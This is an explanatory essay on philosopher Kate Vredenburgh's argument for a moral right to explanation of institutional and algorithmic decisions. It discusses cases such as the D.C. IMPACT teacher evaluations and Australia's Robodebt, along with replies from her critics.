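# Kate Vredenburgh on the right to explanation for algorithmic decisions

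## Vredenburgh's work and the ideas it starts from

A right to explanation requires those who make important decisions about people to tell them why. Debate about it grew after 2016, when the European Union adopted its General Data Protection Regulation, which arguably creates such a right in law for automated decisions. Kate Vredenburgh, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, defends a moral right, which people would have even if no statute recognised it. The duty falls on decision-makers in what she calls hierarchical, non-voluntary institutions. These have unequal authority, and people cannot avoid them or can leave only by giving up important goods. A welfare office is one, and a lender can be one where people need credit to carry out their plans. On her view, such institutions have a duty to tell people the rules behind decisions about them and the reasons for those rules.

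Kate Vredenburgh received her PhD from Harvard in 2019, held a postdoctoral fellowship at Stanford in 2019–2020, and is now an Associate Professor at LSE, according to *Professor Kate Vredenburgh*, a profile by St John's College, Cambridge. Her LSE profile, *Dr Kate Vredenburgh*, lists explainable AI, institutional transparency, the philosophy of work and fair allocation among her research interests. "The Right to Explanation", her main article on the subject, appeared online in 2021 and in the June 2022 issue of the *Journal of Political Philosophy*, according to PhilPeople, a directory of philosophers. "Freedom at Work" (2022) concerns opaque workplaces, "AI and Bureaucratic Discretion" (2023) concerns public administration, and "Fairness and Randomness in Decision-Making" (2025) defends lotteries as a way of allocating goods. She has also written two papers on economics (2020 and 2024),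 about whether the preferences that economists infer from people's choices can explain those choices. Her current LSE project, *Your Boss is a Machine*, deals with AI and workers' autonomy and runs until August 2028.

She described how she came to the topic in an interview at the end of her Stanford year, Stanford HAI's *HAI Fellow Kate Vredenburgh* (2020). At Harvard, knowing little about computer science at first, she had taught in Embedded EthiCS, a programme that brings philosophers into computer science courses to design ethics modules. She then became interested in the European regulation's promise of "meaningful information" about the logic of automated decisions, and wondered what kind of explanation would qualify. Her other starting point was the ordinary experience of facing a large institution without understanding what it is doing, for which she turned to Kafka.

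### Josef K. and the teachers of Washington, D.C.

Vredenburgh (2022) opens *The Right to Explanation* with the story of Josef K. from Kafka's novel *The Trial*. On his thirtieth birthday, K. wakes to find police officers in his room. Neither they nor their inspector know the charge, and the inspector tells him only that he must attend a hearing. K. never learns what he has allegedly done or how the process works, and the authorities execute him on the eve of his thirty-first birthday. Vredenburgh asks why this is horrifying, and she is interested less in the punishment of an innocent man than in what K. is unable to do. The outcome feels arbitrary because nobody in K.'s society can adjust their conduct to laws they do not know. It also feels inevitable because K. cannot contest anything and so cannot show that he is innocent.

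Her second case is a real one from Washington, D.C. In 2009 only eight percent of the city's eighth graders were performing at grade level in mathematics, and the city introduced IMPACT, a system for evaluating teachers, partly to identify weak teachers who might be dismissed. A contractor, Mathematica Policy Research, supplied its statistical component, a "value-added" model. The Hechinger Report's *Were some D.C. teacher dismissals based on flawed calculations* explains that such a model predicts how much a group of pupils would progress under a typical teacher, and the actual teacher's score is the difference between that prediction and the progress observed. According to Vredenburgh, the model was complex and proprietary, and teachers who lost their jobs could find nobody to explain why. Sarah Bax, a mathematics teacher whose colleagues were among those dismissed, asked how anyone could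 justify "evaluating people by a measure" they couldn't explain.

Vredenburgh takes this episode from Cathy O'Neil's book *Weapons of Math Destruction* (2016). In *Beware Hyped Claims of WMD*, Resch (2016), who helped build the model, disputes O'Neil's account. Resch objects that value-added scores never determined a teacher's rating alone. They made up half of the rating at first and 35 percent later, the rest came from classroom observations and other measures, and only about a fifth of teachers received a value-added score. Resch also rejects the charge of secrecy, citing five technical reports on the D.C. model and freely available program code very similar to it.

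Resch had a stake in the dispute, but the reports exist, so "proprietary" is too strong a word, at least for the years they cover. "Complex" is harder to reject. One report, *Measuring Teacher Value Added in DC, 2012-2013 School Year*, covers regression estimates, measurement error in the pupils' earlier tests and a "shrinkage procedure", among other topics, and a teacher without statistical training would get little from it. Even a teacher who mastered the method would not learn from it why a score of this type is a good reason to dismiss someone, so Bax's question remains.

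For the 2012–13 school year, Mathematica also miscalculated the scores of 44 of the 440 teachers whom the district evaluated with the model. Half of the 44 ratings were too low and half too high, and the district fired one teacher because of the mistake, then tried to reinstate them (Ujifusa 2014, *D.C. Discloses Mistakes in 'Value Added' Scores*). How could that teacher have told a miscalculation from a deserved low score? IMPACT itself remains in use, and DC Public Schools has posted its guidebooks for 2026–27.

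### Where opacity comes from

Vredenburgh calls a decision process opaque when the people it affects cannot understand it. The source of opacity that has drawn the most attention is complexity, which she illustrates in *Freedom at Work* with spam filters. Most people can recognise spam but could not write down a rule that reliably catches it. Machine learning instead searches a large body of data for correlations and builds a model from them, which may have thousands of variables joined by a complicated nonlinear function. The model filters spam well, but people find it extremely hard to follow.

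The natural world is also complex, but scientists understand much of it by leaving out properties or introducing deliberate falsehoods until a few important variables and their relationships stand out. Vredenburgh doubts that this works for many machine-learning models, because it is difficult to isolate a small set of explanatory variables. Even a successful simplification might not help much, because the correlations these models use tend to be neither causal nor intuitive. For example, if a model predicted employability from a job applicant's facial movements, an expert who could write out the equation would still not know why facial movements should be related to employability. Vredenburgh adds that this type of opacity is relative to human psychology and to the state of computer science, which has produced techniques for approximating a complex model with a simpler one.

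Trade secrecy is a different obstacle, since a company can lawfully withhold both its data and its trained model. Even if the company disclosed them, most people might still be unable to understand them because they lack technical expertise. A D.C. teacher who has been given a technical report is in roughly this position.

The remaining source of opacity is the division of labour in large organisations. It scatters knowledge of the rules and the relevant facts among many people, so the person who announces a decision may be unable to explain it. Josef K.'s officers and inspector are in this position. The problem can arise without computers, so Vredenburgh applies her argument to bureaucracies as much as to software. "Algorithms just make the stakes more vivid," she writes in *The Right to Explanation*. Pointing out that human officials are often inscrutable too does not rebut her, because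 she agrees and would hold them to the same duty to explain their decisions.

### Informed self-advocacy

According to Vredenburgh, K. lacks informed self-advocacy, a set of related abilities to tell decision-makers one's interests and values, act on an institution's rules to pursue them, and contest mistakes or unfairness. She divides it into representation, agency and accountability. A loan application shows how the three differ.

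A fruit picker who earns most of her income in four months of the year may want to borrow money for a van. Lenders' rules for assessing income are written long before she applies. If they count only the last three months' pay, she will be treated as poor every spring, so she has an interest in telling whoever writes the rules about this problem. This is an interest in representation. Vredenburgh thinks people have an interest in an equal opportunity to influence decisions in public institutions, and a weaker one in private institutions, where it amounts to having their interests taken into account. The interest rests partly on the value of control over the rules that shape one's life. It also rests on what people know, since they are often the best judges of their own interests and a bank may not know what seasonal work is like. The teachers' union in Washington makes a demand of this type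 in its letter *Block Chair Mendelson's IMPACT Task Force*, where it insists that its members should vote on the evaluation system themselves.

The fruit picker wants to qualify next year under the same rule. If she knows that the lender considers existing debt relative to income, she can pay off her credit card before applying in September. Vredenburgh uses "agency" to mean this forward-looking ability to plan one's conduct by the rules. Carrying out such a plan usually takes a series of steps over months or years, and an applicant who has to guess at the criteria may spend that time on the wrong steps.

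Then she applies, and the bank refuses her. Her file shows a missed payment by somebody else with a similar name. Accountability is the backward-looking ability to correct such an error, or to challenge the refusal if the lender has treated her unfairly. Her planning depends on this ability, since she has little reason to pay off the card if her file will be wrong regardless. Vredenburgh argues that it is rational to make long-term plans around a set of rules only if one can be reasonably confident of correcting mistakes, and if no systemic unfairness will defeat the plans anyway.

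None of this guarantees that the fruit picker will get her van. She might have a say in the rule, plan sensibly, check her file, and still earn too little to borrow. The interest is in being able to do these things within an institution.

### What makes an interest a right

Many of people's interests don give them a right to anything. To argue from interests to rights, Vredenburgh relies on the American philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who takes rights to be "constraints on the discretion of individuals or institutions to act". These constraints are justified because they are necessary and feasible means of preventing the unacceptable results of unlimited discretion. Vredenburgh's example is freedom of association, which gives a person control over whom she associates with and stops powerful people from interfering when she gathers a like-minded group.

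Such constraints burden the people they bind and can hurt third parties or even the right-holders, so a proposed right has to meet three conditions.

1. It must protect an interest that is morally weighty, widespread and under threat.
2. It must be necessary, which Vredenburgh explains as protecting the interest better than the alternatives would. This is a comparative test, and less strict than the word suggests.
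3. Its cost must be tolerable. She understands this through Scanlon's contractualism, the theory that a principle is acceptable if it is justifiable to each person, so that no one could reasonably reject it.

To apply the conditions, one first asks what reasonable complaints people would have without the protection, and what it would take to meet them. One then asks what reasonable complaints anyone, including decision-makers, would have with the protection in place. People have the right if it is still justifiable to everyone after the two sets of complaints are compared.

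In the Stanford HAI interview, Vredenburgh puts the matter more simply for a general audience. She compares explanation with healthcare, as something so important that only very high costs could justify a society in not providing it. She also sets rights against cost-benefit analysis. A court system might adopt a proprietary algorithm because it looks more efficient overall, but a defendant with a right to explanation can object even if the efficiency gain is real. The interview and the article differ slightly in emphasis here. The healthcare comparison suggests that a right counts for a great deal but can still be outweighed by large enough total costs. Contractualism, as philosophers usually read it, compares individuals' complaints one by one and does not let many small gains add up to outweigh one person's serious loss. The defendant's objection fits contractualism better.

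Vredenburgh suggested in an interview that different decisions call for different explanations. Criminal law has to be clear enough for people to avoid arrest, while an employer may owe a rejected applicant only a broad explanation. She also suggested that a duty to explain could influence designers before they build a system, since knowing that they will have to justify it gives them a reason to ask whether they should build it at all.

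### Three kinds of explanation

"Why?" can be a request for quite different things. In *The Right to Explanation* Vredenburgh separates intentional, causal and normative explanations, and her example is Aruna, who fails to collect her friend Myisha from the airport. An intentional explanation gives Aruna's motivating reasons, the considerations that she herself took to count in favour of what she did: she stayed at home, say, because she did not want to infect Myisha. A causal explanation gives what brought the failure about. It may mention her motives, but it need not, and "she had a fever" will do. A normative explanation gives the reasons that actually count in favour of staying at home, e.g. that people with a high fever are dangerous drivers, whether or not this crossed Aruna's mind. (Philosophers disagree about whether intentional explanations are themselves a variety of causal explanation,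 and Vredenburgh takes no side.)

The three fit together in Aruna's case, but institutions often provide one without the others. A loan officer may turn the fruit picker down out of dislike for seasonal workers. That dislike is a correct intentional explanation of the refusal, but it doesn't justify it. Or the cause may be a score below some cut-off, in which case she knows what happened but hasn't been told why that score should decide who gets credit.

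Stanford Rewired's *Here's How to Build Trust in Algorithms*, a popular account of Vredenburgh's view, makes the same point using the case of Eric Loomis, whom a judge sentenced to six years in prison after consulting an algorithm that rated him a high risk for reoffending. Loomis asked for the basis of the rating and did not get it. If someone had told him it rested on his criminal record, he would have known the grounds but still had no argument that a criminal record is a suitable indicator of future crime. If the rating had rested on his race, the demand for such an argument would have exposed the problem immediately.

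To determine which of these explanations decision-makers owe, Vredenburgh asks what information a person would need to influence a rule, plan by it, or challenge a decision made under it. She does not adopt a theory of explanation beforehand.

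## Why there is a right, and what must be explained

Vredenburgh's argument in *The Right to Explanation* starts from how large institutions work and concludes that there is a duty to explain. It has three steps: informed self-advocacy matters, only explanations protect it well enough, and the burden of providing them is tolerable. The first two steps can be written as the following premises.

1. In a hierarchical institution, some people have the authority to make rules, back them with sanctions, and distribute important benefits and burdens.
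2. Nobody in such an institution knows all its rules and the relevant facts, and the people who write the rules know too little about the interests of those who live under them.
3. Decision-makers can therefore abuse their power, and they can also make unfair rules in good faith.
4. Where people cannot avoid the institution, its power over them is legitimate and fair only if they can influence its rules, act on them, and have mistakes corrected.
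5. So people in hierarchical, non-voluntary institutions have a weighty interest in informed self-advocacy.
6. Opacity threatens this interest.
7. People are badly placed to influence, follow or challenge a rule unless they know what it is, and also know either the reasons for it or what causes people to meet it. Mere evidence and correlations help them less.
8. So explanations are necessary to protect the interest.

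Premise 4 requires more than hierarchy. Hierarchies can be very useful, for example in producing goods at scale, and Vredenburgh doubts that every difference in power justifies costly protections. Such protections are justified when people cannot stay out of a hierarchy because the institution has coercive or manipulative power over them or distributes goods that matter for justice. The interest in informed self-advocacy therefore depends on the type of society, as does the interest in fair access to credit, which people need only where their plans require private property. By contrast, people have reason to want a right to life under any social arrangement.

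Her examples for premise 4 are punishment and competition. Most people accept that a state may punish someone only if that person had the chance to obey the law, which Josef K. never had. This is a strong case, but it supports only part of the premise. It shows that people need to know the rules, but it does not show that they need to know the reasons for them, since a driver can obey a speed limit without knowing why it is fifty and not sixty.

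The competition example is weaker. Vredenburgh says that applicants for scarce benefits need to be on a roughly equal footing, able to adapt equally well to the criteria, but they would also be on an equal footing if none of them knew the criteria. The example therefore counts more clearly against an employer who lets insiders learn what the panel is looking for than against one who tells nobody. Vredenburgh partly accepts this, since she writes later in the article that equality of opportunity concerns people's relative positions and does not require any absolute level of understanding.

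Vredenburgh derives a claim right, a term that goes back to the legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld. A claim right to explanations obliges the institution to answer, whereas a liberty to seek them would let it refuse. She thinks a liberty is not enough, because access to explanations would then depend on the discretion of the people whose power is the problem.

### What the explanation must contain

In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the American telecommunications regulator, sought public comments on repealing net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all data equally. Before seeking comments, an agency publishes a notice explaining why it wants the change and what authority it has to make it. Vredenburgh asks us to imagine that the FCC had instead asked people only whether it should require providers to treat all transmissions equally. Many people would not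 have understood the question, and others would have had no idea which considerations bear on it. They could still have replied, but their replies might not have reflected their own interests and values.

From this she concludes that representation requires a rule-based normative explanation, which states the relevant rule and the main reasons in its favour. People can then begin to ask how those reasons relate to their own interests and how much weight they deserve. Accountability requires the same kind of explanation, with the emphasis on why the rule was appropriately applied. If a bank tells the fruit picker that it refuses anyone with a recent missed payment, and explains why, she can object that the missed payment was somebody else's.

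The standard is deliberately modest. Political philosophers who write about public justification usually ask for reasons that every citizen should find reasonable, whereas Vredenburgh asks only for the rule and some information about why it is appropriate. People may therefore receive the explanation they have a right to and still think the rule is bad. Strictly, a normative explanation cites reasons that really do count in favour of something, so if there are no good reasons for a rule, the institution would have none to give. But Vredenburgh also speaks of "purported reasons", which suggests that the institution should still state what it takes the reasons to be, so that others can see how poor they are.

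Agency requires a rule-based causal explanation, because to plan, a person needs to know the rule and have reliable generalisations about what causes people to meet it. Vredenburgh prefers causes to correlations because people can act on causes. Even if borrowers who own pianos tend to repay their loans, buying a piano will not make anyone a better borrower. People also need to know the rule because a lender may favour one route to creditworthiness, such as a low ratio of debt to income, over another.

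The philosopher Sally Haslanger objected that this exaggerates how far rules govern institutions. Vredenburgh replies that the account can be extended to norms and practices that produce stable patterns of behaviour. Where officials have so much discretion that people can learn little from the rules about who gets what, she would settle for a causal explanation of the outcomes.

### One loan, explained in two ways

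Vredenburgh's causal explanations differ from the counterfactual ones that *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed for automated decisions. A counterfactual explanation identifies a change in the inputs that would have produced a different output. It doesn't reveal how the model works, so a company can provide one without disclosing its code.

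The fruit picker's van loan shows the difference. The figures and the bank's rule are invented. She earns 25,000 a year and already spends 5,400 of it on debt repayments. The new loan would add 3,600, bringing the total to 9,000, or 36 percent of her income. The bank allows at most 30 percent, so it refuses her.

A counterfactual explanation would be "with 5,000 more income you would have got the loan". This is true because 9,000 is 30 percent of 30,000. She would also have got the loan with 1,500 less in yearly repayments, because 7,500 is 30 percent of 25,000. For someone whose earnings depend on the harvest, the second explanation is probably much more useful, but she will receive it only if the bank happens to choose it.

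Under Vredenburgh's proposal, the bank would tell her that total repayments may not exceed 30 percent of income. It would also explain what generally causes people to repay, for instance that borrowers with lower commitments miss fewer payments because they have money left over when work is scarce. It would not need to reconstruct the causal history of her own refusal. She could then work out both counterfactuals herself, and others such as asking for a smaller loan, whereas she could not infer the rule from the 5,000 figure alone.

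This advantage depends on the rule being simple. Suppose the bank used a model with hundreds of variables, and the best summary of it was that lower repayments usually help. That might be false in her case. She would at least learn from a correct counterfactual what would have changed this decision, which the general explanation could not guarantee. She might reasonably want both explanations when planning under a complex model.

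Counterfactual explanations also carry risks. In *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019) point out that they assume a stable model and ignore decisions in other parts of a person's life. The fruit picker might take a winter job to earn the extra 5,000, lose a benefit as a result, and find in September that the bank has changed its model. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan also find these explanations paternalistic, because the lender has to judge which change would be best for her, and it could judge well only by prying further into her life.

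Pamuk, in *Beyond Transparency*, extends the worry about power with the example of algorithms that estimate the risk of harm to a child at home. Parents might learn from such a system that they could keep their child if they moved house or got treatment for a mental illness. With so much at stake, they would have to comply, without being able to ask what moving house has to do with the risk. The explanation would give them a way to keep their child, but it would also give the state more control over how they live. Causal explanations carry the same danger, since they also show people how to change themselves to suit an institution. Vredenburgh's normative explanations offer better protection because they give the parents grounds to dispute the rule.

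### Is evidence enough?

Premise 7 is that explanations do more for people than mere evidence of wrongdoing. Kyle Behm's case looks like a counterexample. In 2012 and 2013 he applied for several low-skilled service jobs he was qualified for, and every employer rejected him. All the applications involved personality tests, and a friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result. A doctor had diagnosed him with bipolar disorder about eighteen months earlier, although no employer had complained about his behaviour since. His father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint with the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces workplace discrimination law. Nobody had explained the rejections to Behm, but his friend's tip was enough for the complaint, and evidence of this type is easier to produce than an explanation.

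Vredenburgh answers by imagining other people in Kyle's position whose fathers are not lawyers. Most of them, she thinks, would not have complained, because a layperson who learns that a feature counted against her often cannot tell that its use is objectionable. In Vredenburgh's example, a job applicant might discover that an employer rejected her because of her credit score without knowing that the employer treats the score as a sign of trustworthiness, let alone that it is probably a poor one. If she knew the supposed reason, she could dispute it.

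The credit example is convincing, but Behm's case supports Vredenburgh's argument less well. Other applicants in his position lack a lawyer, and it isn't obvious that an explanation would replace one. An employer could tell them that the test measures how well people deal with customers, and they might accept this because it sounds sensible. Behm had evidence and expert help, and he succeeded without an explanation. His case may therefore support free expert advice, which Vredenburgh also includes in the right, more than it supports explanation by itself.

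In a footnote, Vredenburgh grants that protection against discrimination may be morally unusual within the labour market, and says that Behm's case does not show that employers owe explanations for all or most of their decisions.

### Reasons from machines, or results

Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, accepts Vredenburgh's framing, in which a right to explanation exists only if the case for explanations is strong enough to justify the burden of giving them. The case rests on transparency, which helps people check decisions for fairness, protect their autonomy and recognise wider social harm. To serve these purposes, an explanation must identify, at the right level of detail, a "difference maker", a factor without which the decision would have been different.

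In Taylor's example, a lender refuses a mortgage because the applicant has no long-term loan history. This lack of history is a difference maker, and an applicant who knows about it knows what to work on. But to judge whether the system is fair, one needs to know why loan history made a difference. It might be a sign of responsible borrowing, or it might merely correlate with wealth, in which case using it could entrench existing inequality.

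Taylor then raises three problems. First, complex systems may not yield reliable difference makers. Second, an automated system has no motives, so demanding its reasons is like blaming a tree for dropping a branch on one's car. Third, explanations of the required depth would subject banks, hospitals and police forces to far more scrutiny than bank managers ever faced, so the case for a right would have to be strong enough to justify that scrutiny.

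Vredenburgh wrote before Taylor and does not appear to have replied in print, but her article contains an answer to the second problem. Taylor's "reason explanation" gives an agent's own motives, which in Vredenburgh's terms is an intentional explanation. She asks for a normative one. The model has no motives, but people at the lender decided to use it, and they can be asked to defend the use of loan history. Taylor considers the idea that a system has reasons "by proxy", through the company behind it, and objects that companies usually keep those reasons secret too. They do, but a duty to explain is meant to end that secrecy, so the secrecy is a poor argument against the duty.

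The case is harder when the lender does not know why loan history predicts repayment, because the model found the pattern by itself. The lender could then say only that the pattern is accurate, and Vredenburgh does not settle whether accuracy alone is a good enough reason. Her reply to the first problem is also incomplete. It does not require an account of how the system reached a particular decision, but it does require a true description of the system's general rules, and even that may be unavailable for some models.

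Taylor recommends judging automated systems by their outcomes instead. If a system consistently favours the rich or supports racist judicial policies, that is sufficient reason to act, however it reached its decisions. Taylor models this approach on the philosopher Kate Manne's account of misogyny, which focuses on what women face rather than what misogynists think. Examining outcomes is a good way to find group injustices that no individual applicant could see, but it would help the fruit picker much less. Figures showing that a bank rejects seasonal workers twice as often as others would help a campaign against the bank, but she would still not know how to qualify. Taylor concedes that it is unclear how well judging systems by their outcomes can protect autonomy and the other goods at stake.

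### Is the right superfluous?

Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) make a broader attack in *No right to an explanation*. They consider a right to have a specific bureaucratic decision explained, a right based on public reason (the idea that political power must rest on reasons citizens can share), and a right to a higher-level explanation of a whole automated system. They argue that in most cases such a right is unnecessary, impossible to satisfy, or not the best way to secure what matters. They grant that sometimes only an explanation would reveal an unjustified decision, but they think such cases are too rare and scattered to support something as weighty as a right.

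Vredenburgh's proposal is closest to the higher-level version, with elements of the first. She can answer the charge that it is superfluous by arguing that explanation and other protections depend on each other. People refused a state benefit can't use an explanation without an appeals process, and without an explanation they may not know whether to appeal. Whether the explanations are obtainable depends largely on the simplified descriptions of complex systems that she relies on.

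The claim about better means is the most serious threat to her argument, because her test of necessity is comparative. If audits or inspectors worked better, premise 7 would be false. This seems possible for accountability, since a competent auditor with access to thousands of files will probably find more errors than thousands of applicants reading letters. It is much less plausible for agency, because an audit does not tell anyone how to plan. The need to plan is also widespread, since everyone who applies for credit has it. To defeat the whole right, critics would also have to show that something else serves planning and representation better.

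Karlan and Kugelberg also argue that defenders of the right demand more justification for some automated decisions than they do in similar areas of social and natural science policy. This objection applies poorly to Vredenburgh, because she applies the same duty to bureaucracies and takes her main example of a normative explanation from ordinary rulemaking. She could accept the comparison and conclude that people are owed explanations in those other areas too. She would then have to justify a much broader right and the greater burden of providing those explanations.

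Cordasco and Véliz, writing in the *Journal of Business Ethics* in 2026, challenge the foundation of the right instead. They argue that the interest in self-advocacy cannot by itself ground a general right to explanation, because detailed explanations would make some decisions worse. In their view, legality, fairness and trust justify explanations where people are owed them. Their objection is more that explanations can do harm than that people don't need them. The disagreement about grounds may also be smaller than it looks, since Vredenburgh thinks self-advocacy matters because fairness and legitimacy depend on it.

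### Who owes explanations, and to whom

Some philosophers deny that machines make any moral difference here. Suppose an overworked doctor phones a patient, tells him he has a heart problem and needs surgery, and hangs up. The patient has as much reason to demand an explanation as he would if a computer had made the diagnosis. Also, no decision is purely automated, since people chose the training data, set the thresholds and put the system to use, and they are the ones who can answer for it.

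On this view the right protects deliberative agency, the ability to form and carry out plans for one's own reasons. It applies when the missing knowledge is important to a person's life and somebody else is responsible for providing it. Vredenburgh agrees about machines, but her right is narrower. The deliberative account is not restricted to institutions, so it could give Myisha a claim to know why her friend left her at the airport, if the reason mattered enough to her life. Vredenburgh's account gives Myisha no such claim, because it covers only hierarchical institutions that people cannot leave, and a friendship is not one. This restriction keeps the right from spreading through private life, but it also requires Vredenburgh to say where the right stops, and she leaves that open for the labour market.

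Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations*, instead thinks that decision-makers owe explanations primarily to the political community, and only secondarily to the person affected. He argues that power is legitimate only if the people who authorise it can tell that officials are using it properly. He imagines a town whose computer secretly picks a thousand residents as litter constables and keeps no record. A constable who orders a passer-by to pick up rubbish cannot prove any authority to do so, and Lazar concludes that the attempt to confer authority has failed.

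The two views differ when an official makes the right decision in an improper way. Lazar argues that the person affected may have no complaint, but everyone else does, because they share a right to determine who exercises power and how. On his view, the powerful don't have to explain every decision, provided that they can do so on request in terms a reasonably competent citizen could follow. A bank might satisfy this duty by opening its lending system to public examination, even if it sent the fruit picker a one-line refusal. Vredenburgh would still say that the bank had wronged the fruit picker.

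Lazar rightly calls Vredenburgh's argument complementary to his own. Hers gives a rejected applicant grounds to insist on an explanation even if the public has lost interest, while his gives the public grounds to insist even if every applicant is content. But Vredenburgh links accountability to normative explanations, whereas Lazar says it requires causal ones, because he wants to know which people contributed to a decision. He also suggests a use for counterfactuals unrelated to advice, which is to test whether a system treats like cases alike, for example by changing only an applicant's race and seeing whether the result changes.

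Pamuk complains that philosophers who defend explanations, including Vredenburgh and Lazar, have neglected what a good explanation contains. This is unfair to Vredenburgh, who derives the content of the right in some detail. Pamuk argues that an algorithm's rule may make no intuitive sense even to its designers, so governments should instead concentrate on justifying what the system is set up to optimise, how well its makers trained it to do so, and how it distributes benefits and burdens across society. In the case of the Washington teachers, the school district would have to defend to the whole city its decision to make growth in test scores a goal.

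## The cost of explaining and what the law requires

Vredenburgh's last step in *The Right to Explanation* is to argue that the cost of explaining is tolerable. She tests this claim against a dilemma.

An explanation is useful only if it is true and the person who receives it can understand it. If a lender sums up a complicated scoring model in one sentence, the applicant will understand it, but the sentence may omit the reason she was rejected, and she could spend a year acting on it without improving her chances. If the lender describes the model in full, only experts and people who can afford to hire them will be able to use the description. The lender could tailor each explanation to its recipient, but it would then have to collect extensive data about every applicant, record the details of every decision, and pay people to turn all this into something readable. So it seems that explanations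 must be either too crude to help the people affected or too expensive for decision-makers.

Vredenburgh answers that decision-makers owe only high-level descriptions of their rules, and that free experts should help people to use them.

### Knowing the rule without the code

Vredenburgh borrows the idea of functional transparency from the philosopher Kathleen Creel. People have it when they know the general rules that link a system's inputs to its outputs. They don't need to know how the code carries out those rules (structural transparency) or what happened when the program processed a particular file (run transparency). If the fruit picker knows that her bank refuses anyone whose repayments exceed 30 percent of income, and hers are 25 percent, she can tell that a refusal was a mistake. She would need run transparency to discover that the software had misread a digit in her income.

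Experts usually regard decision trees, which sort cases through a series of simple questions, as functionally transparent. Neural networks are much harder to understand, so Vredenburgh relies on simpler models that imitate them. A computer scientist builds a model with explicit rules that reproduces the complex model's outputs, then tests both on new cases to check that their outputs still match. A bank can keep using the complex model to make decisions and use the simple one to explain them. Vredenburgh takes a similar view of organisations. Officials fill gaps in the rulebook with their own rules of thumb, but the rulebook can explain their decisions even if it is only approximately true.

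An explanation based on an imitation of the original model can mislead applicants. If the imitation matched the original in 95 percent of cases, 500 of every 10,000 applicants would receive an explanation that implied the opposite of what happened to them. Those applicants would notice the error, but an applicant might not notice if the two models agreed for different reasons, for example if the imitation refused her because of her debts and the original because of her postcode. Vredenburgh acknowledges the danger that a misleading "pseudo-explanation" will give people an illusion of understanding and give decision-makers more scope to be unfair.

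Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, are more pessimistic. They discuss LIME, a technique that fits a simple linear model to a single case. If a bank's model refuses Steve a loan, LIME builds a linear formula that would also have refused him, and the bank bases its explanation on the formula's weights. Stacey would get different weights, because a linear formula that fits the bank's model near one case does not fit it everywhere. Babic and colleagues therefore call the result a rationalisation. This is a strong objection to using LIME to state a bank's rules, since the bank does not have one rule for Steve and another for Stacey. It is weaker against the imitations Vredenburgh has in mind, which have to match the original model across many new cases.

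Babic and colleagues propose that people can trust a reliable model they can't explain, provided that someone can justify its use. What they mean by a justification is much like Vredenburgh's normative explanation, except that she also wants people to know the rule.

### What it would cost decision-makers

Vredenburgh calls explanations of algorithms "both possible and cheap". A normative explanation adds little to the cost of describing the rule, since decision-makers ought to have reasons for their rules anyway. But she writes that producing causal explanations "requires doing social science", and establishing what causes people to repay loans is usually slower and more expensive than finding what correlates with repayment. Lenders might share the work, but she offers no estimate of the cost.

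Her other evidence is that the law already requires reasons in many areas. For example, British guidance on workplace discipline requires employers to have clear rules and to record their reasons for acting. This is good evidence that organisations can bear such duties for some decisions, but a duty covering every high-stakes decision would be much larger.

A decision-maker could also avoid the problem by using a simpler model. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) points out that decision-makers control how opaque their systems are when they choose an algorithm, and that choosing an explainable one often reduces performance only slightly. If so, a bank that says its model is too complex to explain is partly responsible for that complexity.

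Explanations can also harm third parties, because people may game a rule once they know it. In Vredenburgh's example, a ranking of universities counts recreational facilities as a sign of student welfare, and a university might build them to rise in the ranking without making its students better off. She thinks causal explanations discourage this by directing people towards what produces the desired outcome. But she also wants institutions to disclose the rule, so universities could still game it.

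### Robodebt

Can a general rule help anyone to correct an individual mistake? Vredenburgh's main evidence is Robodebt, the Australian government's automated scheme for recovering supposed overpayments of welfare benefits. A person's benefit depended on their income in each fortnight, but the system took their annual income and spread it evenly over the year. (Her manuscript divides the year into 24 fortnights; there are 26.)

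Suppose a fruit picker earns 26,000 dollars a year, all of it in 13 fortnights, and claims benefits in the other 13. The full benefit is 600 dollars a fortnight, reduced by 50 cents for every dollar of fortnightly income above 200 dollars. These figures are invented to keep the arithmetic simple.

| For the 13 fortnights on benefits | Actual income | Averaged income |
|---|---|---|
| Income per fortnight | 0 | 1,000 |
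| Reduction in benefit | 0 | 400 |
| Correct benefit per fortnight | 600 | 200 |
| Correct benefit in total | 7,800 | 2,600 |

She was entitled to all of the 7,800 dollars she received, but the system would calculate that she owed 5,200. She can find the error without the code or any record of how the system handled her file. Once she knows that the government divides annual income by 26, she can reply that she earned nothing in the fortnights when she claimed. According to Vredenburgh, public campaigns spread this knowledge and people used it to correct their debts. In November 2019 the government conceded in the Federal Court that a debt based on averaged income alone was not valid.

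Robodebt is an easy case, though, because the rule was short and exact. If the government had used a neural network and could tell the picker only that it "usually" treated income as evenly spread, she would not know whether it had done so for her. Even with the exact rule, she might need old payslips to prove when she earned the money.

### Free experts

People don't have time to master the rules of every institution they deal with, and Vredenburgh thinks they shouldn't have to, because they have other plans for their lives. She therefore includes access to free experts and advocates in the right to explanation. Her example comes from Virginia Eubanks's book *Automating Inequality* (2018), which describes Indiana's attempt to automate decisions about who qualified for welfare. Applicants received notices refusing them for "failure to cooperate", which could mean a missing document or an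 unsigned line. They used to call their caseworker to find out which, but Vi Simpson, a state senator, said they no longer had anyone to call.

A caseworker can explain the notice and often helps the applicant challenge it. Vredenburgh argues that this costs less than personalised explanations from the institution, because an expert mostly needs to know how the institution works and can use that knowledge for every client. Experts also see many cases. One person in Kyle Behm's position knows only that several employers turned him down, but an adviser with fifty such clients may have evidence of discrimination.

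Edwards and Veale (2018), in *Enslaving the Algorithm*, give a further reason for such help. They argue that individual rights in privacy law have put an unreasonable burden on the average person, and that more information can create a "transparency fallacy", an illusion of remedy. Among other measures, they favour agencies that act on users' behalf.

An expert may have a conflict of interest if she works for the institution whose decisions she explains. Indiana's caseworkers worked in the system whose decisions they explained, and a bank's adviser might be reluctant to tell a customer that the bank had treated her unfairly. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) proposes rights to test algorithms, with access through licensed representatives in high-risk areas. If an applicant scored 0.73 and the threshold was 0.80, a representative could change her inputs one at a time to see which changes would raise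 her score above the threshold. This would let an expert check whether the institution's description of its rule was true, which Vredenburgh's proposal does not guarantee.

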